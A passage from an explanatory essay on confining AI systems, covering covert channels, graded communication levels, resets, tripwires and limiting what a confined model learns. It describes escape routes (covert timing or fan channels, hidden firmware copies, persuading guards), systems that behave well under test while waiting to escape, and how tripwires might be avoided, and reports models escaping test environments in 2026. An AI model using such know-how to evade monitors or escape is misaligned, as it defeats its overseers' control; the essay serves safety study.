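# Confinement of AI systems and graded control of their communication

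## What does it mean to confine an AI system?

Confining an AI system means running it where it can exchange information with the outside only through authorised channels. Researchers also call this containment or boxing. When software enforces the confinement, they call the environment a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, write and reach. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of safety research, describes confinement as a restricted environment together with strict control over the information that crosses its boundary. Nearly all the difficulty lies in controlling that information.

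Computer security researchers have worked on the problem of confining ordinary programs on shared machines since 1973. Writers on AI extended the problem to hypothetical machines more intelligent than people, mostly from 2010 onwards. It stopped being hypothetical for AI in the summer of 2026, when models got out of their test environments at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as the University of Copenhagen's notice of *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) reported.

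### The customer, the service and the bill

The term "confinement" comes from Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else owns. Techniques of the time could already stop the program from reading anything beyond what the customer granted it, but it could still harm her by doing its job badly or by passing her data to its owner. She can use wrong results as evidence to claim her money back, but a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened.

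The owner has to receive a bill but none of the customer's data. The service writes the bill, though, so it can encode data in it. Suppose the owner has programmed the service to make the amount end in 7 cents if the customer is insolvent. The customer sees a plausible charge of $41.07 and pays it, and the owner learns that the customer is insolvent.

How much information a bill can carry depends on how many different bills the service could have written. Information is measured in bits, and one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of possible messages, so a message chosen from N possible ones carries at most log₂ N bits. If the service may charge any of 1,024 amounts, one bill carries up to 10 bits, enough to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the customer. With four price tiers, it carries up to 2 bits. With a flat fee, the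 amount carries none, since the owner knew it before the service ran. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

The bill is one item in a longer list of possible leaks, which Lampson sorted into storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels.

A storage channel is anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later, such as a file in the owner's directory. Some storage is harder to recognise. If the system prevents one program from writing a file while another reads it, one program can set whether the file is in use and another can test it, so the file's status serves as one bit of storage. A legitimate channel, such as the bill, is meant to carry information out, but the service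 adds extra information to it. A covert channel is not meant to carry information at all. For instance, the service can vary how hard it works the machine, which changes the speed of everything else running on it, and one of the owner's programs can observe the change. Such a channel is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get the data through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the effect on performance is not exactly zero.

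His remedies follow the same division. The operating system can close storage channels fairly easily once they are found, and the main difficulty is finding them all. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed a principle he called masking, under which the customer, not the service, determines what goes into the channel. A bill can be masked by handling it like a purchase order. The owner publishes his prices, the customer computes what she owes, and the service accepts or refuses the job. The service would have to refuse before seeing the data, since a refusal that depended on the data would itself carry a bit to the owner. For covert channels the operating system must also enforce the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the service down or generating meaningless disk activity. This may be very inefficient. A customer who can tolerate some leakage has the less wasteful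 option of capping the channel's capacity, the rate at which it can carry information reliably.

In Lampson's note, confinement is a constraint on how a program runs, so the same program can be confined on one machine and free on another. Lampson required only that a confined program be unable to leak information, and accepted that a program that ran well without confinement might fail under it. The strictest version of his rules, total isolation, forbids a program that keeps no memory between calls from calling any other program. This is sufficient for confinement, but he dismissed it as quite impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. His weaker working rule allows a confined program to call programs that the customer trusts, and requires any other program it calls to be confined too.

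A trustworthy operating system has to block every channel, but he admitted that he saw no rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system. His own list contained the ones he had thought of.

### When the confined program is intelligent

The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people might confine machines more capable than humans and study their outputs safely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combined this idea with Lampson's. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined the AI confinement problem as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, by legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge of the confinement authorises it. An AI that breaks this restriction is said to have escaped.

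In this sense, a system escapes if it sends even one unauthorised bit, for example through the timing of a reply, or receives one. It does not have to copy itself to another computer or seize control of anything. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines a contained machine more formally, as one that leaks no classified information through either the way it computes its answers or the answers themselves. The condition on computing covers Lampson's storage and covert channels, and the condition on answers covers his legitimate channel. An answer also fails the test if a reader could deduce classified information from it, even if the answer never states that information.

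Much of Lampson's scheme also applies to AI systems, but the parties differ. Lampson considered a service that leaks information to its owner, who wrote the code in advance for that purpose. A confined AI needs no outside owner. If it has aims of its own, it may itself want to pass information out, and the receiver can be anyone, including the people guarding it.

In 1973, the person listing the channels through which a program could leak information was competing with another programmer, who had to put his trick into the code beforehand. An intelligent program can look for channels while it runs. *The AI containment problem* describes covert channels as ones that the designers of the confinement did not anticipate, and gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. A list of anticipated channels protects the designers only as long as the system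 finds no others, which becomes less likely as the system gets more capable. Yampolskiy concludes that secure confinement is unlikely over the long term, but that a good protocol can give researchers a little more time.

Masking is even less workable for a confined AI. It worked in Lampson's example because the customer could compute the bill herself. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) changes the example so that the bill comes from a complicated proprietary program that she can neither inspect nor run, and she can judge only whether the amount looks roughly right. She can no longer use masking, and her only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on how much leaks. The user of a confined AI is normally in the same position, because the AI's legitimate channel is the answer to a question, and someone who could work out the answer beforehand would have had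 no reason to ask.

Schroeder de Witt is mainly concerned with what the program chooses to send. Unlike a program that merely follows its specification, a strategic program has a reason to leak the most damaging part of the data, such as a credit score, rather than an arbitrary fragment. Even a small leak can therefore cause serious harm.

The last difference is that the output reaches people, who can let the system out. Lampson's program could use a bill to leak information to its owner, but could hardly use it to manipulate the customer. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in their guidelines for container software, wanted it to protect against social engineering (the manipulation of people) as well as information leakage and cyberattacks from within. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* gives the example of an AI that offers to cure a guard's sick relative in return for its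 freedom. This case is also a problem for Yampolskiy's definition. If the guard has the power to authorise exchanges and the AI persuades him to use it, every later exchange counts as authorised, so by the definition no escape has taken place. The definition could require that the authorisation be free of manipulation, but then somebody would have to judge whether it was, and they could not tell by inspecting files or network traffic.

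### Chalmers and the leakproof singularity

Yampolskiy took the word "leakproofing" from the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 examined the possibility of a "singularity", a runaway process in which AI systems design more intelligent successors, which do the same. Chalmers proposed first creating such systems inside simulated worlds, where they could act freely without affecting us. In the ideal case, the leakproof singularity, nothing gets out of the simulation. Its builders would set up its laws so that no action inside it could cause a leak. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk Chalmers gave on the subject, records the accompanying advice to allow no red pills (the means of leaving the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*) and no external input, and to go slow.

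Chalmers then argued that this ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. A system is useful or interesting to us only if it has some effect on us. For that we must at least observe it, which lets information out, and there would be no point in building a system we never observed.

This argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that a useful confined system has some outflow, not that every outflow is dangerous. Lampson's example of the bill likewise does not show that customers should never pay. Chalmers needed two further premises for his stronger claim that a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will. The first is that the humans in charge will have some way to give the system more access and will be tempted to use it, since many of the benefits depend on that access. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent system could model human psychology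 well enough to find words or behaviour that would lead its observers to let it out. The argument about observation alone does not settle either premise, because they concern human weakness and machine ability.

Chalmers still saw value in confinement. He thought it unreliable but almost certainly safer than giving early systems bodies in the physical world, and he expected at least an initial period in which people could observe the systems without handing over control. If the systems turned out well, their makers could remove the barriers in stages, starting with limited communication. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws a harsher conclusion from the same dilemma. It quotes an earlier judgment that researchers generally regard confinement as impossible to maintain, with Chalmers's "impossible, or at least pointless" as the example. That reading conflates a perfect seal,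 which the dilemma rules out, with a seal good enough for a particular system and purpose, which the dilemma does not address. Most practical work since has been about the second kind, which is why proposals grade communication from none to unrestricted instead of asking for a sealed box.

### Alignment, theft and the off switch

Chalmers separated internal constraints on an AI, which shape its values, from external constraints, which govern its relations with us. Alignment, the effort to make a system want what its makers or users want it to want, is internal, and confinement is external. A confined system may have any aims, so confinement appeals to people who cannot yet tell what a system's aims are. Alignment and confinement can also fail independently. A well-meaning system can leak a patient's records by accident, while effective confinement can keep a malevolent system from doing harm.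 Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, and others recommend external methods only as a supplement to alignment. They argue that these methods become less effective as systems get better at exploiting flaws in human controls.

Confinement also differs from protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, against theft. Weight protection guards against outsiders who want to steal the model, whereas confinement guards against what the model itself does. A company may keep its weights secure but let the running model browse the internet, which leaves it hardly confined. A freely downloadable model may be very well confined if it runs on a computer with no network connection, even though nobody needs to steal its weights. Both concerns apply when a system sends out a copy of its own weights.

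Confinement governs what an AI system can do before anyone uses the off switch, which only ends the run. The difference matters most in testing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) predicts that prudent research teams will test their systems extensively before use, since accidents and defects could turn them into security risks. Testers can switch off a run that goes wrong, but that won't stop a copy already running on another machine or recall information that has already left. Chalmers also had a moral concern about switching off a simulated world. If its inhabitants are conscious, he thought, doing so would be a form of genocide. Their keepers could instead slow the simulation's clock and leave them in isolation, but only while the confinement holds.

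### Out and in

Lampson was concerned only with information getting out. The customer willingly gave the service data, and what the service learned from it could do harm only if it reached the service's owner. Yampolskiy's definition refers to an exchange of information, so it also covers information going in.

Chalmers's premise about psychology gives a reason to limit the information that enters a confined system. A system with no information about human beings has little basis for predicting what would influence them. If it were given human texts, he argued, a sufficiently intelligent system could model its observers and act in ways that led them to let it out, even if nobody ever spoke to it. The same ten-bit output can therefore have more influence if the system already has information about who will read it. According to the report of his talk, Chalmers also wanted to prevent the simulated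 minds from discerning how their observers reacted to them, since they could learn from those reactions which behaviour works.

Information can also reach the system through Lampson's three kinds of channel. A question put to the system is a legitimate input, from which it can learn something about the person who asked. Files left over from an earlier run are a storage channel. Chalmers's example is closer to a covert channel. The designers of a simulated world leave quirks in it, from which a clever inhabitant might infer that the world has designers and what they are like. He advised designers to minimize such hints but doubted that they would catch them all.

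Developing a point made by Chalmers, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* argues that if all information about the real world is classified, and so withheld from the machine, a completely contained machine cannot help with any real-world problem. To propose a treatment for a disease, for example, a system has to know about bodies, and probably about hospitals. Present-day language models have already learned from an enormous body of human writing before they are confined, so the people confining them can decide only what more to tell them.

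## How are levels of communication security defined and chosen?

Information can cross the boundary in both directions, so operators of a confined system must decide what it may receive and what it may send. A communication level combines these two decisions. Yampolskiy proposed a series of such levels and a procedure for finding the right one.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes the scheme as one in which higher levels put more restrictions on inputs and outputs. Babcock and colleagues describe it slightly differently, as a classification by the amount of information shared. These two descriptions can lead to different classifications. For example, banning pictures but allowing unlimited text adds a restriction without much reducing how much information can get out. Letting the system answer only by picking one of 1,024 stock pictures allows pictures but limits each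 answer to at most 10 bits.

### Starting strict and stepping down

The operators begin at a high level of security. Once they have confirmed that the system is safe there for a given time, they reset it to its initial state and move it to the next lower security level, where it may communicate more. They repeat this until they reach a level that allows as much communication as they want. Chalmers had suggested removing the barriers in stages, and this procedure adds a waiting period and a reset to each stage.

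The main argument for starting with strict limits is that any early failure will be small. Suppose a defect makes a system leak confidential data through its answers. A system limited to one yes-or-no answer a day can leak at most 30 bits in 30 days, while one allowed to browse the internet could send out the whole database before anyone noticed.

The operators must still decide how long to wait at each level and what to count as a sign of danger. Both decisions are difficult, and the value of the procedure depends on them.

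### What the reset is for

The reset keeps the system from using at one level what it learned at another. For example, a system limited to yes-or-no answers might learn over three months that its operators read its answers carefully on weekdays and carelessly at weekends. It could do little with this knowledge at that level. But if it still had the knowledge when the operators allowed it to write paragraphs, it could attempt something harmful at a weekend, when they would be less likely to notice.

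The reset also makes the levels easier to compare. If a system keeps learning from one level to the next and its behaviour changes, the operators cannot tell whether the new freedom or the accumulated experience caused the change. If it always starts from the same state, they can at least rule out the experience. *The AGI Containment Problem* sets a related requirement that researchers be able to rerun a system on the same inputs and get the same result.

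According to *The AGI Containment Problem*, a container has to restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test, because deleting the system's memory is not enough. The system should never have device access that would let it rewrite the firmware (the software built into a device, which survives a disk wipe). Babcock and colleagues expect an unsafe system to try to hide dormant copies of itself there, where ordinary deletion would miss them. The container should also stop the system from recovering deleted files from a disk's free space. Experiments that share hardware must not be able to signal to each other, since a copy that has not been reset could otherwise pass information to one that has.

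The operators, however, cannot be reset. They remember the system's earlier answers and may write the next questions with those answers in mind, which brings information from the old level into the new one. The operators could write all the questions before the first run, or new staff could take over at each level. With either precaution, the people watching would make less use of what their colleagues had learned.

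Resets also make it harder to predict how the system will behave in long-term use. If each trial lasts two months and starts from a clean state, the operators see only what the system does in its first two months and know little about what it would do after a year of continuous work. They could keep resetting it every two months once it is in service, but many tasks need a system that remembers what it did last quarter.

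### How much a quiet period proves

Operators who see no trouble at a level have learned something only if a dangerous system would probably have caused trouble there. Let p be the probability, before the trial, that the system is dangerous, and let d be the probability that a dangerous system would give itself away during the trial. Assume for simplicity that a safe system never raises an alarm. After a trial without incident, the probability that the system is dangerous is

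p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If p is 20 per cent and d is 90 per cent, a quiet trial lowers the probability of danger to about 2.4 per cent. If d is 50 per cent, it falls only to about 11 per cent. If d is zero, it stays at 20 per cent however long the trial lasts.

Strict levels tend to have a low d. A system that can only answer yes or no has few ways to misbehave visibly, so its good behaviour is partly due to the restrictions. The evidence is therefore weakest at the start of the procedure, when an error would do the least harm. The operators get good evidence about a loose level only by running the system at that level, where it can do real damage. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes this as a general difficulty with testing, since the tests that would show whether testing is safe may not be safe themselves.

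A system might also behave well on purpose. *The AGI Containment Problem* predicts that systems that know they are being tested will probably want to pass, even if they lack the property being tested. Babcock and colleagues add that such a system might avoid attention until it was confident that people could no longer control it. The reset does not prevent this, because the system needs no memory to wait. Each time it starts, it can see how little its current restrictions would let it achieve and decide to wait.

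A longer trial doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and careless, a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and patient, and an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A careless system has a 5 per cent chance each day of revealing that it is dangerous, while a patient one never reveals this at this level. After 60 quiet days, the chance that the system is dangerous has dropped from 20 per cent to about 11.6 per cent, nearly all of it the chance that the system is patient. Another 60 quiet days lower the chance of danger only to about 11.1 per cent, and no further wait could bring it below that.

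The weight this deserves depends on whether systems really have such motives. Babcock and colleagues derive them from the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that an advanced system with almost any goal will come to seek things like self-preservation and more resources, since these help with most goals. They allow that the thesis may be false, but say it would still serve as a sort of upper bound on the problem's difficulty. A container that holds a system with these drives should also hold one without them.

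The step-down procedure seems to work much better against systems that are dangerous by accident. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a very capable system trained to get high scores in the video game Super Mario Brothers. It explores the game thoroughly and finds bugs, which it treats as part of the game world, just like running and jumping. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code inside the game. In pursuit of an even higher score, the system might also find weaknesses in the software underneath the game and run code on the server. Because it is not trying to deceive anyone, it would exploit the first weakness it found, at whatever level, and operators watching for this could stop it while it was still confined to the game.

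Operators can also raise d by watching for more than bad answers. Babcock and colleagues discuss tripwires, which monitor a running system and shut it down if they detect something suspicious. Some tripwires would examine the system's thinking for signs such as a plan to deceive its developers. Others would check only technical facts, such as whether the system has modified itself or whether code is running where it should not be. The technical kind is easier to build now because it doesn't require understanding how the system represents its plans. Babcock and colleagues also mention fake escape paths that trigger an alarm when the system tries them. These could make a strict level much more informative, since they give a confined system something forbidden to attempt. But a patient system that suspects the exit is fake will leave it alone, and developers who have seen several false alarms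 may ignore the tripwires or switch them off.

### Why a single scale adds a judgement

The step-down procedure assumes that someone has put the levels in order. This is harder than it sounds, because there are two directions to restrict. As an illustration, grade inputs and outputs each as none, restricted or free. This gives nine cases. (They are not Yampolskiy's own levels.)

| | No output | Restricted output | Free output |
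|---|---|---|---|
| No input | A simulated world that nobody observes | A simulated world that reports one measurement a day | A simulated world whose observers can see everything |
| Restricted input | A system that studies vetted files and never reports | A system that answers vetted questions from a fixed list of answers | A system that answers vetted questions with essays |
| Free input | A system that holds a copy of the web and never reports | A system that holds a copy of the web and answers yes or no | An assistant that browses and writes without limits |

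The systems with free input but limited output have to use a copy of the web. A system that browses the live web sends a request for each page, and these requests are output that can carry information from the system to the outside.

The browsing assistant in the bottom right corner of the table is clearly the least restricted system, and the unobserved simulation in the top left corner is clearly the most restricted. For other pairs, which system is at the stricter level depends on the risk being considered. For example, one system has read the web but may only say yes or no, while another sees only vetted questions but may write essays. If the main worry is that the system will leak a patient's records, the essay writer is more dangerous, because an essay has room for the records. If the main worry is that the system will learn how its own confinement works, the system that has read the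 web is more dangerous. The risk of manipulation is harder to judge, because the essay writer has more room to persuade, but the other system may know far more about the people it would have to persuade.

The nine cases make 36 pairs. In 27 of these, one case allows at least as much as the other in both directions, so everyone should agree about which is looser. In the remaining nine, each case is looser in one direction and stricter in the other. There are 42 ways to number the cases from strictest to loosest without contradicting the 27 clear comparisons. Choosing one means deciding how much an extra input matters compared with an extra output. That decision may be sensible for a particular system, but a reader who sees only "level 4" and "level 5" can't tell that anyone made it.

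Measuring all communication in bits, as the description by Babcock and colleagues might suggest, would still require a judgement about whether an incoming bit counts as much as an outgoing one.

This matters for the step-down procedure, since moving from one number to the next might loosen the outputs and tighten the inputs. The quiet period at the previous level would then be evidence about a system that received more information and could send less. To avoid this, operators can follow a path on which each step loosens either the inputs or the outputs and tightens neither. The longest such path includes only five of the nine cases, so operators must leave out at least four. They should also skip the unobserved simulation, because a trial that nobody can observe will be quiet whatever the system does (d is zero, in the terms above).

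A table of inputs and outputs leaves out some of the things that can be restricted in a real system. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an article on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, lists physical isolation, with no control of machinery, separately from limits on what passes between the system and people; a robot that sends no messages can still move things. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for computer systems that isolate malicious AIs, argues that runaway self-improvement requires a model to be able to inspect and update its own or another model's code and weights. It therefore proposes defences such as preventing the processors that run the model from reading or changing the parts of memory that hold the weights. Adding control of machinery and self-improvement to inputs and outputs makes four things to restrict. With three grades for each, there are 81 combinations, and the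 longest path that never tightens any restriction passes through nine of them.

### Scales that grade something else

Other writers on confinement also use grades or levels, but often to measure something other than communication.

*The AGI Containment Problem* classifies containment measures as light, medium or heavy by how much they burden developers. A light measure is about as burdensome as developing and using a software library. A medium measure noticeably compromises the system's performance or ease of development. A heavy measure severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. By this standard, an easily reached off-button is very light, and restricting a system to a few multiple-choice answers is heavy.

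A year later, in their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and the same two colleagues changed the meaning of "heavy". Containment is now heavy if there is strong theoretical reason to believe that even a superintelligent system could not get around it. Examples include allowing only a small number of yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled before anyone sees them, putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place, and using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted. Light containment still means simple and convenient measures, such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds modest costs, and might include specialised hardware, or outside supervisors who watch in real time and are tested by the developers with drills.

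The revised scale therefore mixes two standards, with confidence in security defining its upper end and the burden on developers defining its lower end. The two usually rise together, but not always. Disconnecting a computer from all networks, known as airgapping, places a significant burden on developers, according to *The AGI Containment Problem*, yet does little to protect the test data or the hardware from the system itself. It therefore doesn't provide the confidence that "heavy" now implies. Babcock and colleagues also consider a mechanism that is reliable and fast but doesn't work with the developers' favourite tools. They would grade it medium until somebody fixed the compatibility problem. Its grade would then fall although it had become no less secure, so "light" doesn't necessarily mean "weak".

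On this scale, keeping a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs is a medium measure. This is one of the main things the reset has to do, so a laboratory willing to use only light containment probably can't carry out the step-down procedure properly.

Turchin (2021) models confinement on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants and combines all the known ideas for confining AI into several levels of defence. One level is designing the AI to fail safely, and another is limiting its capabilities. Operators are meant to apply all the levels at once, so that one can still work if another fails, whereas a system in Yampolskiy's scheme is at only one level at a time. Turchin considers confinement a low-quality solution on its own, but recommends it as an additional measure that could stop some treacherous systems.

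How much protection several defences give depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of three defences has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. If the same flaw would defeat all three, the chance is still 10 per cent, and two of the defences add no protection. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommend combining mechanisms of different kinds, such as physical isolation and a virtual machine, rather than several of one kind. They also envisage that a light system would use some of the layers of a medium system, which would in turn use some of the layers of a heavy one. This would at least give the three levels a clear order, which the cases in the table lack.

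Layered defences still depend partly on a strict communication level. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that a system may gain a great deal of control through its outputs, without breaking through the layers in between. If an operator runs a program that the system wrote, or believes a false report from it, even five layers of software may give no protection.

The five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, concern the theft of model weights. As *Guillotine* summarises them, each higher level sets stricter operational requirements for the environment in which the model runs. From level two upwards, the weights are stored only on servers, not on personal devices. At levels four and five, the model runs inside confidential computing environments, which use hardware to shield a computation from the rest of the machine. *Guillotine* objects that the scheme gives no detailed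 technical proposals for implementing the levels and doesn't address the more general problem of sandboxing a malicious AI. That description seems fair, but it is a criticism only if one expected a scheme about theft to cover confinement as well.

A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model is at RAND's level four, under light containment, and at a loose communication level. The three grades cannot be added up into a single measure of safety.

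### Matching a level to a system

*The AGI Containment Problem* separates the container, which enforces a policy, from the policy itself, which the developers have to choose according to how intelligent they think the system might be. If it might be above a certain level of intelligence, they should not allow it to hold two-way conversations while it is untrusted. At higher levels, they should treat even log files and performance figures with great care, since the system might influence the people who read them.

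This advice requires an estimate of the system's abilities, which developers get mainly through testing. But they have to choose a level before the first test. They can begin with an estimate from earlier, similar systems and leave a margin for error. *The AGI Containment Problem* asks for such a margin when it says that a container should remain secure even if the system turns out to be significantly more intelligent than anticipated. It is unclear how large the margin should be. The paper also warns that the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a design intended for a narrower range of tasks, in which case the developers would have had no particular reason to be careful.

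They judged that nothing beyond light containment seemed necessary for the systems of 2016 or likely to be adopted. They expected light containment to be insufficient for work on systems that had shown they could improve themselves. Even if the first judgement was reasonable in 2016, it's a poor guide for the kind of models that got out of their test environments in 2026.

One can also start from the task. *The AGI Containment Problem* recommends the principle of least privilege from computer security, on which a program gets only the access that its job requires. Applied to communication levels, this tells the operators where to stop stepping down, namely at the first level where the system can do the job. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 1,000 compounds to test first. Naming one of them takes about 10 bits. Naming the ten best, in no particular order, takes about 78. A written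 explanation of the choice could take many thousands. If the chemists are going to test the compounds anyway, they may not need the explanation, and the system can stay at a strict level. If they need to judge the reasoning before they spend any money, they have to accept a much wider channel. (How much protection such short answers really give is a separate question, which depends on what one asks.)

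A system may not be safe enough to run even at the lowest level of access at which it is useful. Armstrong and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Security Solutions for Intelligent and Complex Systems*, ask whether confinement could reduce the existential risk from a superintelligent system enough to make it permissible to build one that would be impermissible to build unconfined. They are discussing systems that can only answer questions, which they consider strictly safer than general AIs but not particularly safe.

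Their question suggests a threshold. Suppose a developer will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious harm (all numbers here are invented). A system with a risk of 1 in 10,000 when unconfined does not need confinement. If a system's risk is 1 in 100 when unconfined and 1 in 5,000 at some strict level, the developer may run it, but only at that level or a stricter one. If the risk is 1 in 10 when unconfined and still 1 in 50 at the strictest level at which the system is useful, the developer should not run it at all. The step-down procedure does not obviously allow for this last decision, because it starts with the system already running.

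In practice, nobody knows these probabilities, and an error in them could easily make confinement do harm. Consider a developer who wrongly believes that a strict level reduces the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000, when it really reduces it to 1 in 50. This developer would not have run the system without confinement, but now runs it and takes a risk twenty times larger than the accepted one. So confinement makes each system safer, or at least no more dangerous, but it can also lead people to run systems they would otherwise not have run. I don't see how a scale of levels could settle which effect is larger.

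### What strictness costs

The most direct drawback of a strict level is that it makes the system less useful. *The AGI Containment Problem* says that allowing only a few multiple-choice answers would stop a system from talking its way out, but would also severely hamper its usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study. Developers who see only ten bits a day have little chance of noticing that a system reasons badly or has picked up a strange goal, so a strict level can delay the discovery of the problems that justified it.

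The step-down procedure also takes time. In the nine-case illustration, a path from the strictest case that anyone can observe to the loosest has three stages before the last, so at 60 days per stage the system reaches full communication after 180 days. Because the second 60 days added so little in the earlier calculation, the operators would do better to improve the tripwires than to lengthen each stage.

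Cost may limit the choice of security level less than one would expect. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) includes a design for a physical box to hold BoMAI, a hypothetical AI system. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, another concrete box, and a cage that blocks radio signals. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, so the operator can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart. If the pressure in either near-vacuum rises, the apparatus erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. The paper puts the danger to the operator well below that of working as a coal miner or an astronaut, and the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

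This box confines the operator together with the computer. If it works, the system can communicate only with that person until the session ends. A communication level therefore also needs to specify who receives the output. Such a box may suit a single research project, but a company could hardly use one to offer a product to millions of customers.

Babcock and colleagues expect that any developer who used heavy containment while racing competitors would fall behind. They think responsible researchers have a good chance of adopting measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude, at least once they realise that their system may be close to human level. Researchers who believe they are still far from that point will probably accept only what is simple and convenient. This prediction about behaviour would be less likely to hold under a rule that bound all competitors equally.

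Some of the burden of confinement comes from security tools that are poorly suited to AI work. Babcock and colleagues note that advanced systems will need clusters of connected computers, which the designers of existing sandboxes did not have in mind. The systems also use graphics processors, whose control software is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware. A developer who wants to restrict that access may have to give up speed or rewrite the tools. Engineers could reduce these problems without loosening the communication level, so improving the tools is a more promising way to lighten the burden than relaxing the restrictions.

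People also work around rules that get in their way. Babcock and colleagues worry that researchers may find a container usable until they hit a limitation, then break a critical part of it to get past that limitation. *The AGI Containment Problem* raises a similar concern about airgapping, where developers may create unintended connections to solve a technical problem. A laboratory that chooses the strictest level on paper may therefore end up with looser security than if it had chosen a moderate level that its staff would accept, and its managers may not know.

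## What may a confined system be told?

An in-leak is any information about the outside world that reaches a confined system. It may do no harm by itself, but it can help the system get round its restrictions.

Babcock and colleagues list the information that would most help a system escape: personal details of the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship, books on cybersecurity, and manuals for the software and hardware that the system runs on. A somewhat more capable system could also use indirect sources, such as novels, to learn how people behave. *The AGI Containment Problem* adds details of the tripwires to the list. A system should not be able to inspect the tripwires closely, even if it can examine the rest of its own workings.

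Hiding such details looks like "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a defence works. Security engineers distrust it because attackers can usually study a deployed product. Babcock and colleagues reply that researchers control everything a contained system learns from, so they can keep secrets from it more easily than a software company can keep them from the public.

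A system can still learn about its restrictions by testing them. Suppose a sandbox rejects files above a certain size, and the limit is one of 1,024 possible values. The system can find the limit in ten attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Babcock and colleagues argue more generally that a system able to run experiments may learn about its surroundings without documents, as humanity did.

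### A world with nothing of ours in it

The most thorough defence against in-leaks is to keep the system in a simulated world that reveals nothing about ours. Babcock and colleagues describe a medium version, in which the system deals only with a virtual environment or a narrow, well-defined domain and gets as few clues as possible that it is software in a larger world. They suggest that the program DeepMind trained to play Atari games arguably already met this description.

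But only the game's pictures, scores and controls belong to such a world. The program that plays the game runs on a real computer, and it could learn something about that computer from a delay or a memory fault. In the heavy version, all the system's computation would also run inside the virtual world. Somebody would then have to prove that even a full description of that world was not enough to deduce anything significant about ours. Babcock and colleagues think such a proof may not be achievable.

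Chalmers considered an arrangement closer to the Atari case, in which a program simulates a simple physics and the AI's thinking runs separately. This takes less computing power and makes it harder for the inhabitants to reach their own code and improve it. But inhabitants who examined their simulated bodies would find no brains in them. Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and matter are separate. They might also correctly conclude that their minds run somewhere else, and the designers could not hide the missing brains without giving up the arrangement.

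People disagree about how much a system could learn from such a clue. Babcock and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, a founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that gaining knowledge takes a lot of gradual observation. A few quirks in a simulation matter little if George is right, but designers would have to remove nearly all of them if Yudkowsky is.

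Ignorance could also remove a system's motive to influence the world outside its test, since a system that had never considered that such a world might exist would have no plan to influence it. *The AGI Containment Problem* predicts that systems which know or guess that there is an outside world will probably want to influence it, for instance by copying themselves to other computers.

A system that knows nothing of our world can solve few of our problems. It can work on problems that can be stated without mentioning us, such as a mathematical conjecture. It could also find the shortest route between numbered points from a table of distances, while someone outside kept track of which hospital each number represented. But reducing a practical problem to such a table is usually a large part of the work.

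Withholding information about people also makes alignment harder. Babcock and colleagues want containment mainly for testing systems that learn what humans value, and such systems need information about human preferences. The same information would help the systems manipulate people. There may be a set of information that is enough for learning values and too little for manipulation, but nobody had identified one when Babcock and colleagues wrote, and they expected researchers to need other protections against manipulation.

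### Language models have already read about us

Babcock and colleagues could assume that researchers choose what a system learns from. Developers of language models choose much less carefully. They first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. Even the fairly small experimental models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A collection of that size will normally include psychology, salesmanship, cybersecurity and software manuals, which is most of what early researchers proposed to withhold.

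The strictest input levels are therefore unavailable for these models. An operator can disconnect a language model from every network and give it one vetted question, but the model has already learned from a large part of the web. The reset in the step-down procedure does not remove this knowledge, because the restored state includes everything the model learned in pretraining. Developers could train a system from scratch inside a simulated world, but it would lack the knowledge that makes language models useful.

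They can, however, remove some material before training, and operators can avoid adding to what the model knows when they use it.

### Removing knowledge before training

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make freely downloadable models less useful to someone planning a biological attack. Their method restricts a model's input before the model exists, although they were not concerned with escape.

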